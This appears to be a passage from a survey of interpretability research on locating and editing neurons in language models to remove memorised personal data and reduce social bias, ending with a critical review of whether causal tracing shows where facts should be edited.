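Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, adapted the search for knowledge neurons to private data. A phone number usually consists of several tokens, so their privacy attribution score adds up a neuron's effect on all of them. As in the original method, they use integrated gradients with 20 steps, where ā is the neuron's normal activation:

score = ā × average over the steps of [sum over tokens of (gradient of P(token) / P(token))]

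Dividing by the probability gives more weight to less probable tokens. Suppose a neuron's gradient is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9, and 0.05 for a token with probability 0.1. The first token adds 0.1 to the sum and the second adds 0.5.

To process many records together, DEPN counts for how many of them each neuron scores highly, then sets the activations of the neurons with the highest counts to zero.

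Wu and colleagues trained BERT on emails from the energy company Enron and chose 20 phone numbers that it had memorised. Switching off 200 of its 36,864 MLP neurons lowered the phone numbers' average exposure from 15.7 to 9.8, so an attacker would typically need about 60 times as many guesses. But exposure was only 1.6 in a BERT not trained on the emails, so the edited model still leaked a great deal. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. The results for names are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues report MRRs of 1.21 before editing and 1.15 after, although by their formula an MRR can't exceed 1.

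DEPN's voting tends to select neurons that many records share, so it is better suited to suppressing phone numbers in general than to removing one person's number.

### Learning which neurons to switch off

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss those that back each other up. If either of two neurons can supply Dana's address alone, switching off just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, avoid this by training a mask over all the neurons together. The model's weights stay frozen, and each neuron gets a trainable value that training pushes towards 0 (off) or 1 (on). The training has three aims:

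1. Make the PII tokens less likely.
2. Keep the model's predictions of the training text as a whole accurate.
3. Switch off as few neurons as possible.

The second aim is another difference from DEPN, which scores neurons without accounting for what else they do. The mask also covers units in the attention layers.

The researchers tested GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. The mask lowered memorisation accuracy from 63.3% to 20.0% for PII and from 80.0% to 74.7% for other text. On Enron emails, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 17.7% for PII and from 67.1% to 63.2% for other text. Bringing accuracy on PII close to zero required switching off about 3.5% of neurons, but accuracy on other text began to deteriorate at 2%.

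The selected neurons were spread almost evenly across the layers, whereas DEPN's were mostly in BERT's top layers. Masks for different sets of dates overlapped heavily, while masks for different types of PII overlapped less. This suggests that the method finds neurons for a type of information rather than for individual records. One edited model could still describe an investigation from the court files, but it wrote "the" in place of the witnesses' names.

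The main comparison is with three other privacy defences rather than with random neurons. For the court judgments, the prompts were the original text leading up to the PII, so the results provide little evidence about prompts worded differently.

### Asking in another language

A model trained on personal data in English may reveal it in Chinese. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,434 invented English texts containing names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses, then asked the models for these details in six languages. DEPN lowered the MRR by 23.2% in English, but by only 10.0% to 13.8% in the other languages.

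The researchers therefore ran the neuron search separately in each language. They labelled neurons found in all six languages "universal" and the rest "language-specific". Each model had between 1,439 and 1,754 universal neurons and roughly 300 to 400 language-specific neurons for each language. Switching off both groups lowered the average MRR from about 0.61 to between 0.43 and 0.47, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for DEPN. Average perplexity rose by 4% to 12%. At an MRR of 0.45, the correct tokens still rank near the top of the model's predictions.

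Dong and colleagues also switched off random neurons. The table shows MRRs averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Before | 2,000 selected neurons off | 2,000 random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Random neurons achieved between 35% and 56% of the reduction that the selected ones did, except on Japanese questions to Qwen, where the random neurons worked slightly better. The selected neurons were concentrated in the final layers, and the researchers chose the same number of random neurons without matching their layers, so part of the selected neurons' advantage may come from being in the right layers.

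Translation is a demanding kind of rephrasing, but each language had only one question per type of PII. The invented email addresses may also exaggerate the leakage. For example, a model could guess much of hiroko_sasaki@outlook.org from the name Hiroko Sasaki. The method selects only neurons that score highly across a large share of the records, so it, too, targets types of information rather than one person.

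### Comparing with a model that never saw the names

A neuron that helps a model produce a name may also help it process the sentence around the name. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) separates the two functions using a second model as a reference.

One method fine-tunes two copies of a model with LoRA. The private copy is trained on the real records. The reference copy is trained on the same records with every personal detail replaced by a mask or an invented word, such as "Tavomi" for "Parker". The reference copy is also trained to represent both versions of a record similarly, which makes it depend less on the particular names.

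The search then takes four steps:

1. Find up to 100 records that the private copy leaks. A record counts if the copy ranks the true name first among 50 candidates and the original model doesn't.
2. Measure how far the private copy's representation of each record is from the reference copy's representation of the same record with placeholders such as "[FIRSTNAME]". Integrated gradients estimate how much each neuron contributes to this distance, c_record.
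3. Repeat the measurement with the placeholder version in the private copy as well. This control input gives c_control, the part of the neuron's contribution that has nothing to do with the name.
4. Combine the two contributions into a score, and switch off the neurons that score highly on the most records:

score = (c_record − c_control) / (|c_record| + |c_control| + ε)

The constant ε stops tiny contributions from producing large scores. If ε is 0.01, a neuron that contributes 0.50 with the name and 0.40 without it scores 0.11, while one that contributes 0.04 with the name and 0 without it scores 0.80. The first neuron has the larger difference, but most of its contribution doesn't depend on the name. The search covers attention outputs as well as MLP neurons.

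Shaaban and Elmahallawy switched off either a selected 1.6% of the neurons or the same number of random neurons from the same layers, then tested the edited models on 301 other records. The table shows how often a model ranked the true name first among 50 candidates, where guessing would give 2%. The last column gives perplexity on unseen text after switching off the selected neurons, as a multiple of its original value.

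| Model and data | Before | Random neurons off | Selected neurons off | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, synthetic records | 40.9% | 21.6% | 8.6% | × 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-2B, court judgments | 48.5% | 40.2% | 26.3% | × 1.16 |
| Mistral-7B, synthetic records | 49.2% | 29.6% | 6.6% | × 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, court judgments | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.9% | × 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, court judgments | 36.2% | 36.2% | 28.2% | × 1.11 |
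| Llama-3.2-1B, court judgments | 26.6% | 25.3% | 8.6% | × 5.16 |

This is the strongest evidence in the section that choosing the right neurons matters, because the random neurons match the selected ones layer by layer. Even so, random neurons produced 60% of the reduction for Gemma on synthetic records. The difference was clearer in an extraction attack using 10,240 samples of Gemma's text, where the researchers recovered 474 names before editing, 489 with random neurons off and 59 with the selected ones off. They used only one random set per setting, and they varied the type of attack but not the wording of questions.

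The effect of removal on perplexity depends heavily on the model. Perplexity sometimes improved, probably because the model had fitted its training records too closely, but in Llama-3.2-1B it rose to five times its original value on court judgments and twelve times on restaurant and shop reviews.

The selected neurons also protected people whose records weren't used in the search, so the method suppresses memorised names as a type. It doesn't cover other types of information. In Llama-3.2-1B, a search based on names left accuracy at identifying organisations almost unchanged, at 33.6% compared with 33.9%.

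In the same tests, DEPN suppressed the names but raised perplexity at least 26-fold, in one case after switching off only about 0.01% of the neurons. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, average perplexity over the six languages rose by no more than 14% in any model. Wu and colleagues designed DEPN for BERT, so the two groups probably adapted it differently, and neither result shows conclusively how well the idea works in newer models.

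### Editing features instead of neurons

If neurons mix several functions, the features found by a sparse autoencoder might be more precise targets. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Knowledge Microscope* with a method called FeatureErase. Because features aren't part of the model itself, the method uses the autoencoder to find which MLP activations make up a feature, then zeroes weights applied to the strongest of those activations.

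The researchers taught two Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, each phrased in six ways. After the edit, the models failed to answer about 80% of the original questions, compared with about 65% when the researchers switched off neurons instead. On rephrased questions, the models failed to answer about 70% after the edit and 25% after neurons were switched off. Switching off neurons had mostly stopped the models from answering one wording of each question.

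FeatureErase also did less damage than the neuron edits, though the damage was still substantial. The edited models answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 20% after the neuron edits. The tests show that the private facts became harder to retrieve, but not whether the models lost individual records or lost such facts in general.

The comparison with neurons also does not show whether the chosen features are special. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, examined this for a related technique that changes activations while the model runs, but not the weights. They trained three models on invented medical records and looked for features linked to names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses at three layers in each model. In each of the resulting 36 cases, they pushed the activations away from the selected feature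 and, separately, equally far in a random direction.

In 17 cases, the intervention lowered the average log-probability of the private tokens by at least 0.3 (a fall in probability of about a quarter or more), which would usually count as a success. Only one of these cases also pushed the tokens well down the model's ranking and had at least five times the effect of a random direction on both measures. At one layer of Gemma, random directions suppressed all four types of PII more strongly than the selected feature did. A large enough disturbance in any direction makes a precise string less likely.

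The one success was a name feature in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. It worked with all nine prompt formats, including Korean and JSON, and changed scores on three knowledge tests by no more than one point. In two of the failed cases, the models lost 12 to 34 points. So a clean feature for a type of PII can exist, but the usual selection method rarely finds one. Lee and colleagues didn't test FeatureErase itself, which would need the same comparison.

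### Removing leaked passwords

Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, tried an edit based on ROME. They used LoRA to fine-tune OPT-1.3B, a small Facebook model, on customer-support messages mixed with 200 passwords from a public list, making 200 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. Prompting the model with "My credential is" recovered 37 of the passwords.

The layer to edit was chosen by comparing the model's activations on real and altered passwords. This is a simpler test than causal tracing, because it doesn't check whether restoring an activation brings the password back. The activations for all the passwords were then averaged into a single rank-one update.

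| Strength of update | Passwords recovered | Next-word accuracy on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |

The stronger update removed every password but also most of the model's ability to predict ordinary text, and further training restored accuracy only to 19%. A model this damaged would probably fail to recall passwords whichever layer the researchers had edited. They could have tested this by editing a randomly chosen layer, but they report no such edit. They also used only one prompt. Because the update is an average over all the passwords, it suppresses them as a group and can't remove one customer's password alone.

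### Removing everything about one person

An erasure request may cover all the information a model stores about a person. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to this task. For each person, they collected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into prompts phrased in several ways. They then looked for changes to the activations that make the model output a response such as "I don't know".

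Optimising the change for each prompt separately can produce conflicting changes, so that the model loses a person's birthplace but retains their career. Han and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the changes close to their average, then use MEMIT's formula to convert them into weight updates.

The method was tested on 100 well-known people, using a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct for each one. Editing lowered the model's score on questions about the person from 79.6 to 15.9, while ordinary MEMIT lowered it to 26.6. On adversarial questions, such as role play, the edited model scored 22.0. General knowledge hardly changed, but the score on closely related facts fell from 90.7 to 72.2. In a separate set of ten people, the score on related facts fell from 87.6 to 53.5.

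This is the only method in the section that clearly targets one person's record, but its effects still spread to other people's records. In another test, the researchers removed five people's records from the same model one after another. When they removed the actor Jackie Chan's, the score for someone listed as "Warren", whose record they hadn't yet edited, fell from 0.76 to 0.26.

Han and colleagues' choice of prompts preserved related facts better than a random choice. They didn't compare the edited layers with random ones. Taking the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the name made little difference to forgetting, with scores of 14.2 and 12.9 on the ten people.

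The method would be harder to use for Dana Whitlock than for a film star because Wikidata is unlikely to have an entry for her. The developer would have to collect facts about her to make the model forget them. The edit also depends on her name. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.10 on simple questions but 0.23 on questions that replaced the name or other key words with synonyms. Someone who asked for the email address of the accounts manager at Dana's company might still get Dana's.

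## Can social bias be located and reduced?

A stereotype is harder to define as an editing target than a leaked phone number. If a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she", the sentence is grammatical and may well be true. The bias lies in how much more likely the model is to write "she" than "he", and in whether similar gaps appear for engineers, cleaners and surgeons. An edit therefore targets a difference between outputs for different groups, rather than a wrong answer that can be replaced with a right one.

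### Measuring bias with sets of sentences

Several of the studies below use StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a model three versions of a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys". The second version replaces "soft" with "determined", which goes against the stereotype, and the third replaces it with "fish", which makes no sense. The stereotype score is the percentage of sets in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful version beats the nonsense one, so 100 is ideal. The ICAT score combines them:

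ICAT = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

Suppose we test a model on ten sets. It ranks the stereotype higher in seven, and it ranks a meaningful version above nonsense in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Its stereotype score is 70, its language modelling score is 90, and its ICAT score is 90 × 30/50 = 54.

A model that ranked the sentences at random would get 50 on the first two scores and an ICAT of 50, which is hardly worse. Damaging a model can therefore improve its stereotype score. The score also ignores the size of each preference, so a model that slightly favours the stereotype in every set scores worse than one with extreme preferences in both directions.

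### Attributing the gap between two groups

The search for components behind such gaps goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure one neuron's effect, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it has for "man", then measured how much the ratio changed. In GPT-2, relatively few neurons and attention heads accounted for much of the effect.

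Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, replaced these interventions with a gradient score called integrated gap gradients, or IG². (A different Liu led the study of general neurons in Llama 2.) It is the integrated-gradients score for knowledge neurons with one change. Instead of the probability of a right answer, it uses the gap G between the probabilities of two groups:

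G(a) = |P₁(a) − P₂(a)|

score = ā × ∫₀¹ G′(αā) dα

As before, a is the neuron's activation and ā is its normal value. An example with two invented neurons and the prompt "The gender of this lonely person is __" shows why the change matters.

| Neuron | P(female), neuron off → on | P(male), neuron off → on | Ordinary scores (female, male) | IG² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 |
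| B | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.08, −0.02 | 0.10 |

Neuron A helps the model name any gender, while neuron B favours one. Ordinary integrated gradients would pick out A.

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of selection on BERT. Switching off the IG² neurons lowered the stereotype score from 56.9 to 52.8 and the language modelling score only from 87.3 to 86.6. Switching off every neuron that ordinary integrated gradients linked to either group gave a better stereotype score, 51.0, but cut the language modelling score to 31.5, which means the model usually ranked meaningless sentences above meaningful ones.

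Random neurons had little effect on the gaps, although Liu and colleagues don't report drawing them from the same layers as the selected ones. The selected sets averaged about one neuron for gender and 15 for ethnicity. They were also specific to particular stereotypes, so a developer would need a separate search for each one. For ethnicity, rewording the prompt left about 11 of the 15 neurons in the set, but changing the pair of groups or the kind of judgement left almost none.

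### Gender neurons and general neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) traced how Llama-7B completes "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man". They counted units inside attention heads as neurons, along with those in the MLP layers. Several of the most important neurons, which they call gender neurons, promote words for one gender and suppress words for the other. One MLP neuron in layer 20 has a value vector that promotes "herself", "mother" and "woman". Its activation is 1.09 for the nurse and −0.03 for the guard. An attention neuron in layer 18 promotes "himself" and "male", and its activation is −0.41 for the nurse and 0.38 for the guard. Since the gender neurons also promote words such as "mother" and "sister", removing them might also affect sentences that refer to someone's actual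 gender.

The search also found general neurons, which are in the first layers and respond to the marker that opens every text. Setting two of these to zero cut accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. The model's answer to "3+5=" changed from 8 to 1, because zeroing the two neurons weakened later neurons that the sum depends on. For example, the activation of a neuron that promotes "eight" fell from 3.79 to 0.48.

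Both neurons ranked among the ten most important for gender bias, even when Yu and Ananiadou averaged over 1,000 sentences. A neuron can score highly for bias because nearly everything the model does depends on it, and adding more examples of bias doesn't filter it out.

Their method therefore starts with 150 candidate neurons and discards those that act mainly at the opening marker. It then switches off the rest one at a time, measures the effect on bias and arithmetic, and keeps 50 to edit. The table shows results for Llama-7B. The WinoGender column gives the average difference between paired sentences about men and women, so lower is better.

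| Edit | ICAT | WinoGender | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| The 50 filtered neurons | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons from their earlier, unfiltered method | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| LoRA on sentences with the stereotypes reversed | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

The most damaged model has the best ICAT score. The filtered edit avoids the damage but has only a small effect on bias. Without a comparison with random neurons, it's hard to tell how much of that effect comes from choosing the right neurons.

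### Training an editor to even out the probabilities

Zeroing a neuron is a blunt change. BiasEdit, which Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *BIASEDIT*, instead trains small editor networks to calculate weight updates. An editor receives the gradient of a debiasing loss for one matrix and outputs a change to that matrix. Its training minimises

loss = KL(stereotype, opposite) + KL(opposite, stereotype) + λ × KL(before, after)

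KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first two terms are the debiasing loss, which pulls the two meaningful sentences towards equal probability. The third term is the retention loss, which keeps the nonsense sentence as improbable as it was before the edit. λ sets the weight of the retention loss. Gemma-2b's language modelling score fell by about 5 points with the retention loss and by 28 to 62 points without it.

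BiasEdit changes the matrix of value vectors in one to three blocks near the end of the model. Xu and colleagues tried the first three and last three blocks and reported the best choice for each model. Llama 3 8B's stereotype score fell from 72.3 to 49.2 for gender, from 65.0 to 53.5 for race and from 60.9 to 51.1 for religion.

The model's language modelling score fell by 10 to 13 points, and its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, although the paper describes the impact on other abilities as small to none. The editor computes each update from a batch of the test sentences, so the main results measure how well it reduces bias on sentences it has already been given.

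Results from a version of the test with synonyms cast doubt on the measure. Before editing, Llama 3's stereotype score for gender was 72.3 on the original sentences but 45.4 when synonyms replaced the key words, so much of what the benchmark counted as gender bias depended on particular words. On the synonym version, editing brought Llama 3 closer to 50 but moved Mistral-7B further away, from 48.2 to 58.2 for gender and from 53.5 to 58.2 for religion.

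### Strengthening instead of suppressing

A model can call a statement prejudiced when asked and still produce similar statements itself. Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, tried to use that knowledge in a method called KnowBias. (FiNE and NeuronTune come from separate studies whose first authors are also called Pan.) It has three steps:

1. Put 45 yes-or-no questions to the model, such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is no. The questions cover gender, race and religion but name no particular group.
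2. Use integrated gradients to find neurons that raise the probability of the expected answers, and combine the sets found for the three subjects. This gave 138 to 723 neurons per model, at most 0.21% of the total.
3. Multiply the activations of these neurons by 2, or by 3.5 in Qwen3-4B, whenever the model runs. The weights stay the same.

The table compares KnowBias in Llama-3.1-8B with BiasEdit and with CRISPR, which switches off neurons linked to biased answers. The first three columns are ICAT scores from a part of StereoSet in which the model chooses a follow-up sentence. The last column gives accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It shows a range where the method produced a separate model for each kind of bias.

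| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 57.8% |
| CRISPR | 54.8 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 46.6% to 50.0% |
| BiasEdit | 61.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 39.8% to 54.8% |
| KnowBias | 61.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 54.9% |

KnowBias does best in every column, but it lowered this model's scores on four tests of general ability by two to four points. It also made some measures of bias worse. On CrowS-Pairs, another set of paired sentences where 50% is neutral, the same model's score rose from 56.8% to 58.0% for gender and from 57.3% to 62.1% for religion.

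The effect carried over between kinds of bias. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing neurons found with questions about race alone raised the gender score from 70.0 to 85.5, slightly more than changing neurons found with questions about gender. These neurons were much less specific to one kind of bias than the IG² neurons in BERT, which hardly overlapped between stereotypes.

Pan and colleagues also amplified the same number of randomly chosen neurons in this model. This produced 7% of the improvement for gender and 19% for race, but more than half of it for religion. The choice of neurons clearly matters for gender and race.

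It is less clear whether strengthening neurons is better than suppressing them, because KnowBias and CRISPR act on different neurons. A fair test would strengthen and suppress the same neurons. One result counts against BiasEdit's approach of evening out probabilities. On a benchmark where some questions call for treating groups differently, such as questions about laws that apply to only one group, BiasEdit lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score for recognising relevant differences from 24.1% to between 20% and 22%, while KnowBias raised it to 32.7%.

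But the usual target of equal probabilities is questionable for KnowBias too. In one example about race, amplification raised the probability of "He was looking for a car to steal" from 11% to 50%, equal to that of a harmless alternative. StereoSet's scoring method rates this result as ideal, although few people would call it an improvement.

### Do the neurons carry over between languages?

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, applied IG² to English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They turned stereotypes into prompts such as "[___] are always too sensitive", compared the probabilities of "Women" and "Men", and switched off the 500 highest-scoring neurons. They then measured bias with BBQ, which asks questions that the text leaves open. An invented example is "A man and a woman took the maths test. Who failed?" The right answer is "unknown",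 and the score is

bias = (share of questions not answered "unknown") × (2 × stereotyped share of those answers − 1)

If a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 30 of the other 40, its score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Knowledge tests before | Knowledge tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
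| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama's bias fell by 85%, but Llama also lost the most knowledge. Some of the improvement could be damage, because a model that picks answers at random blames both groups equally often and so scores zero for bias. The bias score also covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each unedited model was most biased, and almost any disturbance would tend to reduce the bias measured in such extreme cases.

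For comparison, Gamboa and colleagues switched off neurons that are active mainly on one kind of biased text. This lowered bias by only 1% to 20%, which suggests that the IG² selection contributes something, although they didn't test random neurons. With IG² selection, the reduction varied by language. In Olmo, bias fell by 56% in Filipino and 5% in German, while in Gemma it fell most in German.

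Gamboa and colleagues also searched in each language separately and compared the resulting sets of 500 neurons. Pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons, which is low but far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. English and Chinese shared the most, and pairs with Filipino generally shared little. They suggest that models store bias differently in languages with less training data. However, the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexuality, while the others covered seven kinds of bias, which alone could reduce the overlap.

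Different kinds of bias shared more of their neurons, between 11.4% and 80.8%. Gender, nationality and social class were often among the kinds with the most overlap. Liu and colleagues found almost no sharing in BERT, but they selected at most about 15 neurons per stereotype instead of 500 per kind of bias, and larger sets are more likely to overlap. The suppression test used neurons found in all four languages together, so it doesn't show whether an edit based on English alone would reduce bias in Filipino.

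### Early layers or late ones?

Gamboa and colleagues found most bias neurons in the top layers, with a sharp peak in the last two of Llama's 32. Disability was an exception, with more neurons in early layers. Liu and colleagues also found most bias neurons in the last three layers of both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. Yet *What Changed?* (2022) located the strongest gender effects in GPT-2's first two layers, counting the word embeddings as a layer.

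*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) also found gender-related neurons mostly in early layers. It compared activations on feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to find neurons that respond to only one category. On the larger of its two datasets, these neurons were concentrated in the first three layers.

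The findings may be compatible, because the methods measure different things. You et al. select neurons that respond to gendered words, which can be detected in the earliest layers. IG² instead looks for neurons that change the probability of the answer, and this is easiest to do just before the output. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) notes that a single neuron in a lower layer of a deep model tends to have little effect on the output, because later layers transform its contribution. IG² could therefore miss early neurons that matter as a group.

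Training can also change which layers the neurons are in. FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text rewritten to counter stereotypes, has a lower stereotype score than RoBERTa (58.6 compared with 62.5) but about as many IG² neurons. The first two layers contain 26.0% of these neurons in FairBERTa, compared with 2.9% in RoBERTa. In Olmo, by contrast, later training to follow instructions hardly changed the neurons' distribution.

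Xu and colleagues chose where BiasEdit should edit a model based on side effects. Their version of causal tracing pointed to both early and late blocks, but editing the early ones harmed language modelling more.

### Changing the gender of generated text

You et al. had the models rewrite sentences in feminine, masculine or neutral form, and switched off the neurons tied to the two unwanted forms. The effects on word choice were small. With Qwen on the larger dataset, the share of feminine words in feminine rewrites rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one word in 600. With Llama it rose by 0.89 points. Neutral wording such as "they" or "firefighter" became more common in only one of four tests.

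Two human judges saw a clearer benefit. They rated 200 outputs and found the requested gender in 94% to 99% of the edited model's sentences, compared with 85% to 87% before editing. One judge thought the edited model preserved the meaning less often, in 86% of cases rather than 93%, while the other saw no loss. Editing neurons chosen by two other methods changed unrelated gender words much more, but You and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen neurons.

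This tests whether a model can follow an instruction about gender, not whether it makes nurses female when the prompt leaves gender open. The debiasing results for BiasEdit, KnowBias and the multilingual models come from tests in which the model scores prepared sentences or chooses between given answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that chat models need tests on generated text. A company that uses an edited model to draft job references would still have to check whether it describes men and women differently.

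## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Xu and colleagues chose which blocks BiasEdit would edit by the side effects of editing them, whereas Meng and colleagues relied on causal tracing to choose the early-to-middle MLP layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still attributes mainstream methods' choice of early layers to those layers' role in recalling facts. Nobody knows which weights store a fact in an ordinary model, so researchers can't directly test the seemingly obvious idea that changing the fact should mean changing those weights. They can only check whether edits work better in the places that tracing picks out.

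### Comparing tracing and editing, fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They traced each fact by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to give each fact a false new answer, repeating the edit at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was

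rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.951, the score is 0.931/0.98 = 0.95.

If tracing showed where to edit, the facts with the strongest tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit at layer 6. They were slightly harder, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (Meng and colleagues count from zero and call MEMIT's layers 3 to 8.)

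Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, and when nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing results to predict. This objection is weaker for the paraphrase score, which measures whether the new answer also appears when the prompt is reworded. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in that score, so most of the differences were between facts edited at the same layer. Adding tracing results still increased the explained variation by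 just 2.4 percentage points.

The result held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and with a method that locates facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so facts being spread across too many layers to locate doesn't explain it.

### Changing the task to suit tracing

Tracing measures what restores a correct answer, whereas ROME inserts a wrong one. Hase and colleagues therefore tested ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers on four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. For each task, the table shows the method for which tracing helped most.

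| Task | Aim of the edit | Method | Explained by layer | Explained by layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer likely | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer unlikely | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
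| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Fact forcing | Make the right answer likely even though noise hides the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use. Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and also aims to restore the right answer. The 3.2-point gain was statistically significant, but a developer would still do better to ignore tracing and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

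Fact erasure is the task most relevant to privacy, and tracing added at most 0.3 points there. But "erasure" here means only that the right answer became less likely on the tested prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fact remained in the model in some other form.

### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 of a model add 6 to the score for "Seattle" when the prompt asks where the Space Needle is. A developer edits layer 6 so that it adds 9 to the score for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", even though layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. ROME is well suited to overriding later layers because it can keep searching for a new output vector until the new answer outweighs whatever those layers add.

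An early edit could also work by changing what later layers receive. If the edited vector makes the Space Needle resemble a Paris landmark, layers 16 to 20 may themselves promote "Paris". In both cases the edit works even though it was made outside the layers that supplied the original answer.

Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a difficulty with it, because swapping the layers of a transformer usually ruins the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream. Their experiments don't explain why it seems to matter so little for these edits.

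### One layer for nearly every fact

Later work suggests that locating each fact helps so little because almost every fact can be edited well at the same layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) used a refined version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma 3 12B. It compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer usually came close, with success rates mostly above 95%.

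The gap was widest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, but even there a fixed layer did much better than the layers chosen by causal tracing.

| Model, WikiBio | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

Datta and colleagues picked the first two kinds of layer using results on the test questions, which gives those layers an advantage over layers picked by tracing. But they found that a layer chosen using one set of facts generally worked well on others.

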